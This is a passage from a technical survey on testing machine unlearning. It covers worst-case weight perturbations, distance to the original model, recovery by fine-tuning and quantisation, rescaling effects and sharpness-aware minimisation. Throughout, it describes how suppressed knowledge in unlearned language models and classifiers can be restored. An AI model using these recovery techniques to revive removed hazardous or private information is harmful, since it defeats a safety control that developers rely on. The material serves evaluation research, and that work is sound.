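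Foret and colleagues give a formula for the one-step solution that also covers measures of perturbation size other than Euclidean length. If the limit ρ applies to the largest change in any single weight, the solution moves every weight by ρ, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If ρ limits the sum of the absolute changes, the solution changes only the weight with the steepest gradient. The same ρ therefore allows different amounts of change under different norms. In a model with seven billion weights, for example, a cap of 0.0001 on the change in each weight allows a Euclidean length of up to 8.4. Wu and colleagues set the limit for each layer as a fraction of the length of that layer's weights, because typical weight sizes differ between layers and because some networks compute exactly the same outputs after their weights are rescaled.

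An evaluator may perturb every layer or only some. Allowing more layers to change at the same total radius cannot lower the true maximum, because the perturbation can leave the extra layers unchanged. A search confined to the three layers that RMU edits might miss a way to recover the information by changing other layers.

The number of steps, their size and the number of starting points determine how thoroughly the evaluator searched for the worst-case perturbation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report the number of passes over the data and the learning rate, but their table of recovery settings lists neither the batch size, which is needed to calculate the number of steps, nor the number of restarts.

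Restarting an attack from new random points can reduce accuracy more than adding steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports attacks on the inputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts reduced accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts reduced it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images. Mądry and colleagues had found restarts less important. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar losses every time, although they acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. These results are all for images with at most a few thousand values each. It is unclear whether searches over billions of weights behave the same way, and 1,000 restarts on a large language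 model would take a great deal of compute.

### Random noise

A simpler test would add random noise of length ρ to the weights and see whether the forgotten material comes back. In a large model this is a far weaker search. Take a random direction, represented by a vector of length 1 with d entries. The squares of the entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The same holds for the vector's component along any fixed direction, including the gradient. The typical overlap between a random direction and the gradient is therefore about

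$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where an overlap of 1 would mean that they point the same way. For seven billion weights this is roughly 0.00001. If a perturbation along the gradient would raise the recovery objective by 1, random noise of the same length would typically change it by about 0.00001, and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. Trying many random directions hardly helps. The best of a million would typically have about five times the usual overlap.

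This calculation uses only the slope. The effect of noise also depends on the curvature averaged over all d directions, so a few directions in which the forgotten performance returns quickly would contribute almost nothing.

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation on an adversarially trained network. Random noise clearly raised the loss only when each layer's noise was as long as the layer's weight vector. A chosen perturbation raised it much more at 0.5% of that length. The network had roughly 11 million weights, so the slope alone would suggest that random noise must be about 3,300 times as long as a chosen perturbation to do the same damage. But noise as large as the weights themselves is much too large for the slope to be a good guide. The experiment also measured damage, and restoring a particular forgotten ability by chance is presumably harder, because far fewer random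 changes repair a network than harm it.

### An example with two weights

A network with two weights, a and b, and output a·b can illustrate the whole procedure. Its original weights are (2, 1), so it outputs 2, which the developer wants it to forget. One unlearning method sets only b to zero, giving (2, 0). This is suppression, because the 2 is still in the weights and b blocks it from the output. Another method sets both weights to zero, giving (0, 0). Both networks output zero, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

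The next step is to find the largest output that a perturbation of length 0.5 can produce. The gradient of a·b is (b, a), which at (2, 0) is (0, 2), so the one-step method puts the whole perturbation into b. This moves the weights to (2, 0.5) and the output to 1. A second step of length 0.5, with the total perturbation then scaled back to length 0.5, shifts a little of it into a and raises the output to 1.02. Further steps approach the true maximum of about 1.03, at weights of roughly (2.11, 0.49), which restores just over half of the original output.

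At (0, 0), the best perturbation of the same length moves both weights equally, to (0.35, 0.35), where the output is only 0.125. The test therefore separates the suppressed network from the erased one by a factor of about eight. Random noise is much worse at separating them, because the output averaged over all perturbations of length 0.5 is exactly zero for both networks.

The one-step method cannot find even the 0.125, because the gradient at (0, 0) is zero and gives no direction. The multi-step method also gets stuck if it starts at δ = 0. Starting from almost any random point avoids this, because the gradient there leads towards one of the two best perturbations, (0.35, 0.35) or (−0.35, −0.35).

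A zero gradient does not prove erasure. Suppose the network has a third weight, c, an output of a·b·c and original weights of (2, 1, 1). If the developer suppresses the output by setting both b and c to zero, the gradient, (bc, ac, ab), is zero even though a is still 2, so a one-step test would detect nothing. A multi-step search from a random start would find an output of about 0.25 at radius 0.5, compared with 0.02 for a network with all three weights erased.

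The gap between suppression and erasure also depends on the radius. In the two-weight network, the largest output reachable from (2, 0) grows at first like 2ρ, while the largest reachable from (0, 0) grows like ρ²/2. At a radius of 0.1, the suppressed network recovers about 40 times as much output as the erased one. The suppressed network can regain its full original output of 2 at a radius of about 0.92, and the erased network can do so at a radius of 2.

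## How near is near: radius, scale and distance from the original model

In the two-weight network of the previous section, a radius of 0.5 separates the suppressed version from the erased one, but at a radius of 2 both can regain the full output. The same problem arises in large networks because a search can reach any set of weights, including the original model's, if the radius is large enough. A recovery result therefore means little until the evaluator can say whether the radius was large or small for that model.

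### The original model sets an upper limit

Let θ_o be the original model's weights and d their distance from the unlearned model's:

$$d = \|\theta_o - \theta_u\|_2$$

A search with a radius of d or more has the original model inside it, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} r(\theta_u + \delta)\ \ge\ r(\theta_o) \quad \text{whenever } \rho \ge d$$

If the perturbation radius is at least the distance from the unlearned model to the original, some allowed perturbation restores the original model, whatever unlearning did to the outputs. The same is true of a retrained baseline when the radius reaches its distance from the original. Full recovery at such a radius is therefore not evidence that unlearning only suppressed the information. A practical search may still miss the original model because it does not use the original's location.

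Full recovery can happen at a radius smaller than the distance unlearning moved the weights. In the two-weight network, suppression moved the weights a distance of 1, but a radius of 0.92 is enough to recover fully. Erasure moved them about 2.24, and a radius of 2 is enough.

A developer who has both models can compute the distance d between them directly from their weights. They can also interpolate between the unlearned model's weights and the original's, and score the models along that line. The model a tenth of the way back to the original is at distance d/10 from the unlearned model, so a worst-case search with that radius has failed if it recovers less than that model does.

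Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, scored models along this line on the MUSE benchmark. The models could behave much like the original for a large part of the way, with strong forgetting only in particular stretches. Recitation of the forgotten text (VerbMem) declined early and fairly smoothly, while the ability to answer questions about it (KnowMem) declined later. Moving back toward the original model should therefore restore the answers before the recitation. Where the strong forgetting happens close to the unlearned end, a radius much smaller than d should restore much of what was forgotten. These predictions are inferred from models on a single line, but a worst-case search within the same radius would do at least as well.

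An evaluator who does not know d can run the same search on the retrained baseline. Zhang, Xia and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 at radii including 0.4 and 0.8. After gradient ascent or an influence-function update, the search restored accuracy on some forgotten classes nearly to its level before unlearning. After fine-tuning on the retain set, accuracy stayed close to the baseline's at 0.4 and was below it at 0.8. They suggest that fine-tuning did better partly because it used more retain data and took more steps. More steps may also have moved the weights further from the original, so that the same radius covered less of the distance back.

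### Forgotten images that return without being shown again

The best evidence on distance comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025). In *From Dormant to Deleted*, they made image classifiers unlearn particular training images. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. The main forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a network usually classifies typical ones correctly even if it wasn't trained on them, so its accuracy on those is little evidence of what information it retains.

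The retrained baseline recognised slightly under 50% of these pictures. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, brought accuracy down to around that level. SCRUB pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while keeping those on the retain set close. Circuit Breakers does something similar to the internal activations. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for ten passes over the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the baseline's accuracy stayed the same after the same fine-tuning.

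The fine-tuning did not include any of the forgotten pictures, so it could not have taught them to the networks. General improvement at recognising aeroplanes cannot explain the jump either, because the baseline would have improved too. The information must have been in the unlearned weights. A simple test of the outputs had not detected it. When Siddiqui and colleagues used this test to guess whether a picture had been in the training data, they were right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the baseline, where chance is 50%.

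The result was similar when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes. The baseline's accuracy started very low and stayed low, but several unlearned networks again reached nearly 100%. Fine-tuning on test images, which were never used in training, produced somewhat weaker recovery, so the original training images seem to help.

The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short distance. In general, the further a method had moved them, the less accuracy came back. Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the original and unlearned weights in different proportions to test networks along the straight path between them. For SCRUB, accuracy stayed high along the whole path. The path from the original to the retrained baseline had a barrier, a stretch where the mixed networks performed badly. Barriers also appeared for two of the more resistant methods, both of which fine-tune on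 the retain set with a penalty on large weights.

They then designed methods to push the two models apart.

- Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by fine-tuning on the retain set.
- Distance regularisation fine-tunes on the retain set with a reward for moving away from the original weights.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises the loss at the midpoint between the two models, which creates a barrier.

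Weight distortion and distance regularisation resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a higher barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little and resisted recovery less well. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than barriers do.

Resistance reduced accuracy on ordinary test images. The table compares weight distortion with plain fine-tuning on the retain set under a penalty on large weights. The last two columns give the results after further fine-tuning on the retain set, as an attempt at recovery.

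| Unlearning method | Passes over the data | Test accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy after recovery attempt | Forget accuracy after recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with penalty | 1 | 93.8% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning with penalty | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

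Weight distortion takes effect after a single pass, but test accuracy stays about four points below that of a network that has forgotten nothing, even after the further fine-tuning. Accuracy on the forget set rises by about 13 points with 100 passes. Some of that rise may be general repair, since test accuracy improves too, but some may be forgotten information coming back.

The findings mostly carried over to other settings. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger images, accuracy on the forgotten pictures after fine-tuning on the retain set was 63.5% for the baseline, 93.4% for SCRUB and 73.9% for distance regularisation. With ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights, distance regularisation became vulnerable. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that reusing the settings from the smaller network caused the vulnerability.

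### The direction of recovery

Fine-tuning on the retain set might restore forgotten material by moving the weights out of a fragile state or by moving them back towards their original values. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using networks small enough for a person to read the knowledge directly from the weights.

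Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The formula is true if any clause is. After training, the clauses are visible as groups of large weights in the first layer. Kodama and colleagues removed a clause by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector (the weight change produced by extra training on the clause), or by distillation, which meant training a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They counted the clause as recovered once the network again detected at least 80% of the cases that satisfied it.

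For formulas whose clauses shared no variables, fine-tuning on only the other clauses brought the erased clause back within 60 steps in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after task-vector subtraction. Both methods had barely changed the relevant weights. The cosine distance from the original weights, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, was at most 0.017. For the distilled networks it was about 1, and the clause never came back.

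To find the direction of recovery, the researchers measured what share of the movement in each neuron's weights for one clause during fine-tuning lay along the line of the earlier erasure. Across 13 types of formula, the average share after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses was between 0.96 and 1.00 for task vectors and between 0.77 and 0.99 for gradient ascent. With four to eight weights per clause, movement in random directions would give an average share of only about 0.3 to 0.4. The measure does not distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the return of the clause suggests the weights were moving back.

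If larger networks behave the same way, the straight line to the original model is a good place to look for recovery, and d is a natural unit for the radius. But these networks are tiny, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

The distilled networks also failed to recover the erased clause within 60 steps when the fine-tuning data covered all the clauses, but they learned it in a median of 17 steps from examples of that clause alone. So part of their resistance was difficulty in learning the clause from mixed data. The better reason to believe that distillation removed the clause is that the new network started from random weights and trained without examples of it.

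### Far away is not the same as removed

The test can miss information that is still in the model if the original weights are too far away. The noise in weight distortion has a length of about 66, which is 0.02 times the square root of 11 million. Zhang, Xia and colleagues used the same type of network and the same dataset, and the largest of their radii mentioned above was 0.8. If a search within that radius of a distorted network found nothing, it would still have left nearly all of the distance back to the original unexplored.

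A small change to the two-weight network shows how misleading the test can be. Suppose the output is a·max(b, 0), so b contributes only when it is positive. The original weights are still (2, 1), giving an output of 2. If a developer sets b to −5, the output becomes zero, and no perturbation shorter than 5 can change it. At a radius of 0.5, the test recovers nothing from this network but recovers an output of 0.125 from one with both weights set to zero. It would therefore rank the network with b = −5 as more thoroughly unlearned, even though a is still 2.

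The distance d can also be misleading. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the network's weights but not its outputs. A developer could suppress some information with a tiny edit and then shuffle the neurons, which would make d large without changing the recovery curve. The relevant distance is therefore to the nearest copy of the original model, counting versions with reordered neurons as copies.

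### Paths between unlearned models

An unlearning method can usually end at more than one set of weights. Researchers can often join two separately trained networks by a curve through weight space along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity. Cheng and Amiri looked for curves between pairs of unlearned models made from the same original, requiring the retain loss to stay low and the forget loss to stay high along each curve. They trained the midpoint of a quadratic curve to achieve this and scored 16 models spaced evenly along it.

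On MUSE, a smooth curve connected two NPO runs with different random seeds, and forgetting was good all along it. Cheng and Amiri measured barriers as the largest rise in the forget scores above the worse endpoint. For a forget set of 1% of the data, the barrier was 18.1 points in a model with one billion weights and 7.5 in one with eight billion. For a forget set of 10%, it was 2.9 points in the smaller model and 0.0 in the larger. But the smoother curves came with worse unlearning, and a curve between two models that have both failed to forget can easily be flat. Barriers were also larger when the two runs differed in more than their random seed. When only one run ordered its training examples by difficulty, for example, the largest barrier was 8.8 points, compared with 3.0 when only the seed differed.

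Models with nearly the same forget score can still differ widely on other measures. Along a curve between two RMU models, recitation and question-answering scores hardly changed, but PrivLeak, a score for whether a model reveals what was in its training data, ranged from about −100 to +100. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that two unlearned models with the same forget score and a smooth curve between them are equally safe.

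Such a curve is also poor evidence of removal, because training kept the forget loss high along it, whereas a worst-case search looks for weights that lower the loss. Weights that recover the information may lie a short distance off the curve. Cheng and Amiri also examined straight lines from unlearned models to retrained ones. For most methods, with NPO the exception, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly along the line, even when both models were equally useful. They take this to mean that most methods reach their low scores by a different mechanism from retraining.

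### Quantisation, a perturbation nobody chose

Some changes to a model's weights happen in ordinary use. Quantisation, for example, rounds the weights to a coarse grid to save memory, and people who do it usually have no interest in the forgotten material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation can still undo unlearning. Language models unlearned with methods that protect the retain set kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% after quantisation to 4 bits per weight.

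The results on the MUSE news articles include the controls needed to interpret this.

| Model | VerbMem, full precision | VerbMem, 4-bit | KnowMem, full precision | KnowMem, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained baseline | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |

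After rounding, the NPO model reproduces almost as much of the forgotten text as the rounded original does. Rounding changes the baseline little, so it does not produce this text in a model that never learned it.

With N bits, the spacing of the grid is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a block of weights. The spacing is an eighth of the largest weight at 4 bits and 1/128 of it at 8 bits. Unlearning usually changes weights very little. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, for example, while training Llama 3 8B used 0.0003. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most weights therefore round to the same value as they would have before unlearning. If unlearning moved every weight by a tenth of the grid spacing, about nine in ten would do so. At 8 bits, where the grid is 16 times finer, they found little recovery.

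Quantisation is a large perturbation compared with d, the distance between the original and unlearned models. In the same example, rounding moves a weight by about 0.29 of the spacing on average (root mean square), nearly three times as far as unlearning did. A worst-case search with that radius would include the original model, but the result shows that rounding can recover the information without a search.

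Siddiqui and colleagues found no such effect in their image classifiers. As they reduced the number of bits, forget accuracy stayed the same until the networks stopped working at close to 8 bits. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have far more weights, so unlearning changes each one less. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the language models did not recover much at 8 bits either, and the image classifiers stopped working before they reached 4 bits, where the language models recovered.

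As a remedy, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried unlearning with a larger learning rate, but only in the parts of the model that matter most to the forget set. On the Harry Potter books, this cut the 4-bit VerbMem score of NPO with a retain loss from 66.0 to 0.0, but at full precision the score on questions about the retain set fell from 57.0 to 46.1. With gradient difference, the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero. As with the image classifiers, moving the weights further made recovery harder and the model worse. The result is also ambiguous in the same way, because a weight can cross a grid line without the model losing the information.

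### The same model at a different scale

Even an evaluator who knows d can get different results from two copies of the same model. Many networks use rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones alone. For any positive number α,

$$\max(\alpha z, 0) = \alpha\,\max(z, 0)$$

so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this to criticise the idea that networks in flat regions of the loss perform better on new data. They chose α so small that the whole first layer fitted inside the radius. A perturbation could then wipe out the layer, so the network looked very sharp although its behaviour had not changed.

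The recovery test has the same weakness. In the network with output a·b, multiplying a by 0.1 and dividing b by 0.1 turns the suppressed weights (2, 0) into (0.2, 0). Both versions output zero, and anyone who knows the factor can still work out the 2. But a perturbation of radius 0.5 can raise the output to about 1.03 in the first version and only 0.20 in the second, not far above the 0.125 it can reach in the erased network. Restoring the full output takes a radius of 0.92 in the first version and 1.86 in the second.

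Expressing the radius as a fraction of d does not solve this problem. The same rescaling turns the original weights (2, 1) into (0.2, 10), so d grows from 1 to 10. Full recovery takes 92% of d before the rescaling and 19% after.

Some networks also divide out the overall size of certain weights. Multiplying those weights by 100 doesn't change the output, but it makes a perturbation of fixed length about a hundredth as effective. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling such a network can make a minimum look arbitrarily flat. A developer can rescale weights unintentionally, since a penalty on large weights changes their scale as a side effect. When two unlearning methods are tested at the same radius, the difference between their results may therefore be partly due to the size of their weights.

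### Measuring the radius against the weights

The obvious remedy is to limit each change as a proportion of the weight it affects. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define such a limit for training:

$$\|T_w^{-1}\delta\|_2 \le \rho, \qquad T_w = \mathrm{diag}(|w_1|, \dots, |w_k|)$$

The length of a perturbation δ can be measured relative to the weights by first dividing each entry of δ by the size of the corresponding weight. For example, the pairs of weights (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) have the same product, and a change of 0.1 in the first weight of the first pair counts the same as a change of 0.3 in the first weight of the second. Kwon and colleagues prove that sharpness measured this way does not change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the loss unchanged. Its rank correlation with the gap between training and test loss was 0.64, compared with 0.17 for sharpness at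 a fixed radius.

This limit has a serious flaw for testing unlearning. A weight of zero cannot move, because any proportion of zero is zero. At (2, 0), the perturbation recovers nothing because it cannot change b, the weight that needs to change. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's size to keep their calculation stable, and use 0.01 in their experiments. This lets b move, but it also makes the limit depend on scale again.

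An evaluator who has the original model could measure changes against its weights instead. The table gives the largest output that each kind of limit allows in the a·b network with ρ = 0.5.

| What the limit applies to | Suppressed, (2, 0) | Suppressed and rescaled, (0.2, 0) | Erased, (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Change relative to the model's own weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
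| The same, with 0.01 added to each weight's size | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.00001 |
| Change relative to the original model's weights | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.25 |

Only the last limit gives the two suppressed versions the same score and still separates them from the erased network. The two scores match here because the original was rescaled in the same way, to (0.2, 10). If unlearning changes the scale, they no longer match. The network at (0.2, 0) recovers only 0.32 when measured against an original of (2, 1).

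Coarser limits partly avoid the problem with zero weights. Wu and colleagues' limit for adversarial training, described in the previous section, is a fraction of each layer's length, so a zero weight can move as long as the rest of its layer is not zero. This limit also cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers. Kwon and colleagues reject layer-wise limits because one can also rescale a single neuron in a rectifier network, by multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by the same factor. This changes the relative sizes of the weights within a layer, which the layer's total length does not capture. For image networks, they instead use the length of each filter, the group of weights that detects one pattern. A zero weight can then move unless unlearning has set the entire filter to zero.

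Rescaling is only one way to change a model's weights without changing the function they compute. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore treats immunity to rescaling as desirable but not sufficient in a measure of sharpness. A relative limit also does not help detect information that is far from usable. In the network with output a·max(b, 0) and weights (2, −5), limiting each change to half the weight's magnitude lets b rise only to −2.5, so the output is still zero.

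## The mathematics shared with sharpness-aware minimisation

Kwon and colleagues devised their relative limit for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that begins each step by finding the small change to the weights that most increases the training loss. SAM computes that change with the one-step formula described earlier for the recovery test. Several unlearning methods now use SAM, which was developed for a different purpose, to make forgotten material harder to restore.

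### SAM and its two gradients

Foret and colleagues wanted image classifiers to make fewer mistakes on new images. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and earlier studies had suggested that solutions in flat regions of the loss generalise better. SAM therefore minimises the highest training loss within a radius ρ, rather than the loss at the current weights alone:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

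The inner maximum is the sum of the loss at θ and the sharpness, which is how far the loss can rise within the radius:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta) = L(\theta) + \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta)\Big]$$

One update works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of training examples.
2. Move the weights to θ + ρg/‖g‖₂, where the loss on the batch is higher.
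3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step using the gradient from line 3.

Each SAM update requires two gradient computations instead of one, so Foret and colleagues let their comparison networks train for twice as many passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, SAM still reduced one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, it raised test accuracy from 26.2% to 77.9%.

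The paper that introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) proves that, with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights θ, plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ². The theorem motivates SAM but guarantees little for a real network, so the case for SAM is mainly experimental. With 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, the extra term exceeds 1 unless ‖θ‖ is less than about 14% of ρ, and a bound above 1 is useless for an error rate.

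### An adversary that undoes forgetting

Fan and colleagues apply the same procedure to the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten. In the min-max objective given earlier, the inner search finds the weight change that most undoes the forgetting. The outer step uses the gradient at the changed weights to compute an update that would restore forgetting there, then applies that update to the original weights.

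Fan and colleagues set the perturbation radius ρ to 0.01. In a model with seven billion weights, that allows a typical change of about 0.00000012 per weight. Relearning has no such limit, so any resistance to it has to hold well beyond the radius used in training.

### Where curvature enters

Let g be the gradient of the forget loss at θ, and let v = g/‖g‖₂ be its direction. The one-step formula, with its predicted gain of ρ‖g‖₂, gives

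$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta + \rho v) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|_2$$

To a first approximation, then, SAM adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. Minimising that penalty means differentiating it, and since g is itself a first derivative, second derivatives appear. The matrix that holds them is the Hessian, H. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|_2 = \nabla_\theta (g^{\top}g)^{1/2} = \frac{Hg}{\|g\|_2} = Hv$$

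The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. For seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, but nobody needs to write it out, because two gradients are enough to estimate the product:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \mu v) - \nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\mu}$$

where μ is a small step. Setting μ to ρ and rearranging shows that the gradient SAM computes at the moved weights is approximately g + ρHv. This is also the gradient of the penalised loss, so SAM responds to curvature even though it never computes a second derivative.

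Foret and colleagues nevertheless describe their algorithm as dropping the second-order terms. What they drop comes from the fact that v itself changes with θ. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, give the full gradient of the one-step loss:

$$\Big(I + \frac{\rho}{\|g\|_2}\,H\,(I - vv^{\top})\Big)\,\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \rho v)$$

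SAM keeps only the I in the large brackets and drops the rest. The dropped part contains the matrix I − vvᵀ, which removes whatever lies along v. When ρ is small, the gradient at the moved weights lies almost entirely along v, so the dropped part shrinks with ρ². It is also divided by ‖g‖₂, so it can matter when the gradient is small. This fits an experiment by Foret and colleagues, in which the updates with and without the dropped part pointed in nearly the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. The network trained without the dropped part had the lower test error, which they could not explain.

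Fan and colleagues infer from the penalised loss that training drives Hv towards zero. The mathematics does not guarantee this. Training on the penalised objective can settle wherever

$$g + \rho Hv + \lambda \nabla \ell_r = 0$$

and the three terms can cancel while each remains large. Their method may well flatten the forget loss in practice, but that has to be measured.

### What the straight-line approximation misses

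In this notation, the leading error of the one-step formula is ½ρ²vᵀHv. This error can be large, as in a loss with a single weight x and curvature 100, L(x) = 50x². At x = 0.01 the loss is 0.005 and the slope is 1. With ρ = 0.05, the gradient penalty gives a worst nearby loss of 0.055, but the true value is 0.18. At the minimum, x = 0, the slope is zero, so the penalty is also zero, although the loss can rise to 0.125 within the same radius. With ρ = 0.001 and x = 0.01, the estimate is 0.006, close to the true value of 0.00605. Dauphin and colleagues warn that the penalty is a very poor approximation to the one-step loss unless ρ is close to zero.

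A step along the gradient can also miss the worst direction. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) compares several versions of sharpness, for very small radii, among models that fit their training data. Minimising the loss in the worst direction favours models whose greatest curvature is small. Minimising the loss one step along the gradient favours models whose smallest non-zero curvature is small, even if their greatest curvature is large. Minimising the average loss over random directions favours models whose total curvature is small.

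SAM's updates reduce the greatest curvature when each step uses the whole training set, because the gradient gradually lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. When each step uses a single example, they reduce the total curvature instead. Wen and colleagues say that the gradient need not line up this way for the small batches common in practice. A model trained with SAM may therefore still have a direction of high curvature that its training never penalised, so a recovery test needs to search for one.

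Another common simplification is risky for unlearned models. Dauphin and colleagues split the Hessian into two parts, one of which is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the model's outputs. Many analyses ignore this part because it vanishes when the model fits the data. But an unlearned model is meant to fit the forget set badly, so this part need not vanish for the ordinary loss on that set.

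### Two sign conventions for the same search

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, also train against a worst-case weight perturbation, but their inner search is a minimisation where Fan and colleagues have a maximisation. The difference comes from the loss. Choi and colleagues use the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, L_f, which is high when the model has forgotten. An adversary who wants the material back has to lower it. If the unlearning loss of Fan and colleagues is simply the negative of the ordinary loss, as in gradient ascent, the two searches are identical:

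$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) = -\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L_f(\theta + \delta) \qquad \text{when } \ell_f = -L_f$$

With negative preference optimisation (NPO), both searches still look for the easiest recovery but give the examples different weights. Differentiating the NPO loss with respect to the log-probability of an answer gives

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

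where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. An answer whose probability has not changed has a weight of 1. With β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability has fallen by 50 has a weight of about 0.013. An adversary using the NPO loss therefore concentrates on answers that unlearning has barely suppressed, while one using the ordinary loss treats the log-probabilities of all answers alike. An evaluator who uses the NPO loss to search for recovery could miss an easy way to restore the most heavily suppressed answers.

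### How SAUL treats the retain set

Fan and colleagues balance forgetting against usefulness with the fixed number λ. Choi and colleagues instead set a threshold α for how high the forget loss must be, and minimise the retain loss subject to that:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta_r\| \le \rho_r} L_r(\theta + \delta_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\|\delta_f\| \le \rho_f} L_f(\theta + \delta_f) \ge \alpha$$

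On the forget side, δ_f is the weight change within a set radius that most helps recovery, and the loss must stay above the threshold even under that change. On the retain side, δ_r is the change, within its own radius, that most harms the abilities the model should keep. The retain side is ordinary SAM, and it makes those abilities less sensitive to weight changes but does not make recovery harder.

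A multiplier λ, which here varies during training, controls how hard each step pushes towards forgetting:

$$\lambda_{new} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \mu\,(\alpha - L_f(\theta + \delta_f))\big)$$

In this formula μ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the multiplier changes. Suppose α is 10, μ is 0.1 and λ is 0.2. If the perturbed forget loss is 7, the multiplier rises to 0.5 and the forgetting step becomes stronger. If the loss is 13, the multiplier falls to zero and the update uses only the retain set. Choi and colleagues keep separate running averages of the forget and retain gradients, so that neither distorts the step size for the other.

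Choi and colleagues approximate each perturbation with a single gradient step, so the algorithm checks the forget constraint at only one point within the radius. A longer search might find a point where the loss is below α. They also say that robustness to weight perturbations does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

The threshold also differs from the standard set by a retrained baseline. In the main TOFU experiment, the threshold α is 10. If that is the usual average loss per token, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8. A model that had never seen the biographies would still have a far lower loss on ordinary English, so the constraint requires heavy suppression rather than the behaviour of a retrained model.

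### Flatness is not removal

SAM is a training method, while sharpness is a property of any set of weights, however they were trained. A worst-case recovery test leaves the trained weights unchanged and measures how much forgotten performance a perturbation can restore. All three involve searching within a radius, but a good result in one does not guarantee one in another.

SAM can improve a network even if sharpness is a poor predictor of which networks perform well on new data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compares many networks, including language models, using measures of sharpness that account for rescaling. Sharpness did not correlate well with performance on new data. It correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

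Sharpness in the usual sense is also the wrong measure of recovery when applied to the ordinary loss on the forget set, because it measures how far that loss can rise, whereas recovery makes it fall. For a slope of 1, a curvature of 4 and a radius of 0.25, the loss can rise by 0.375 but fall by only 0.125. With negative curvature, it could fall further than it could rise.

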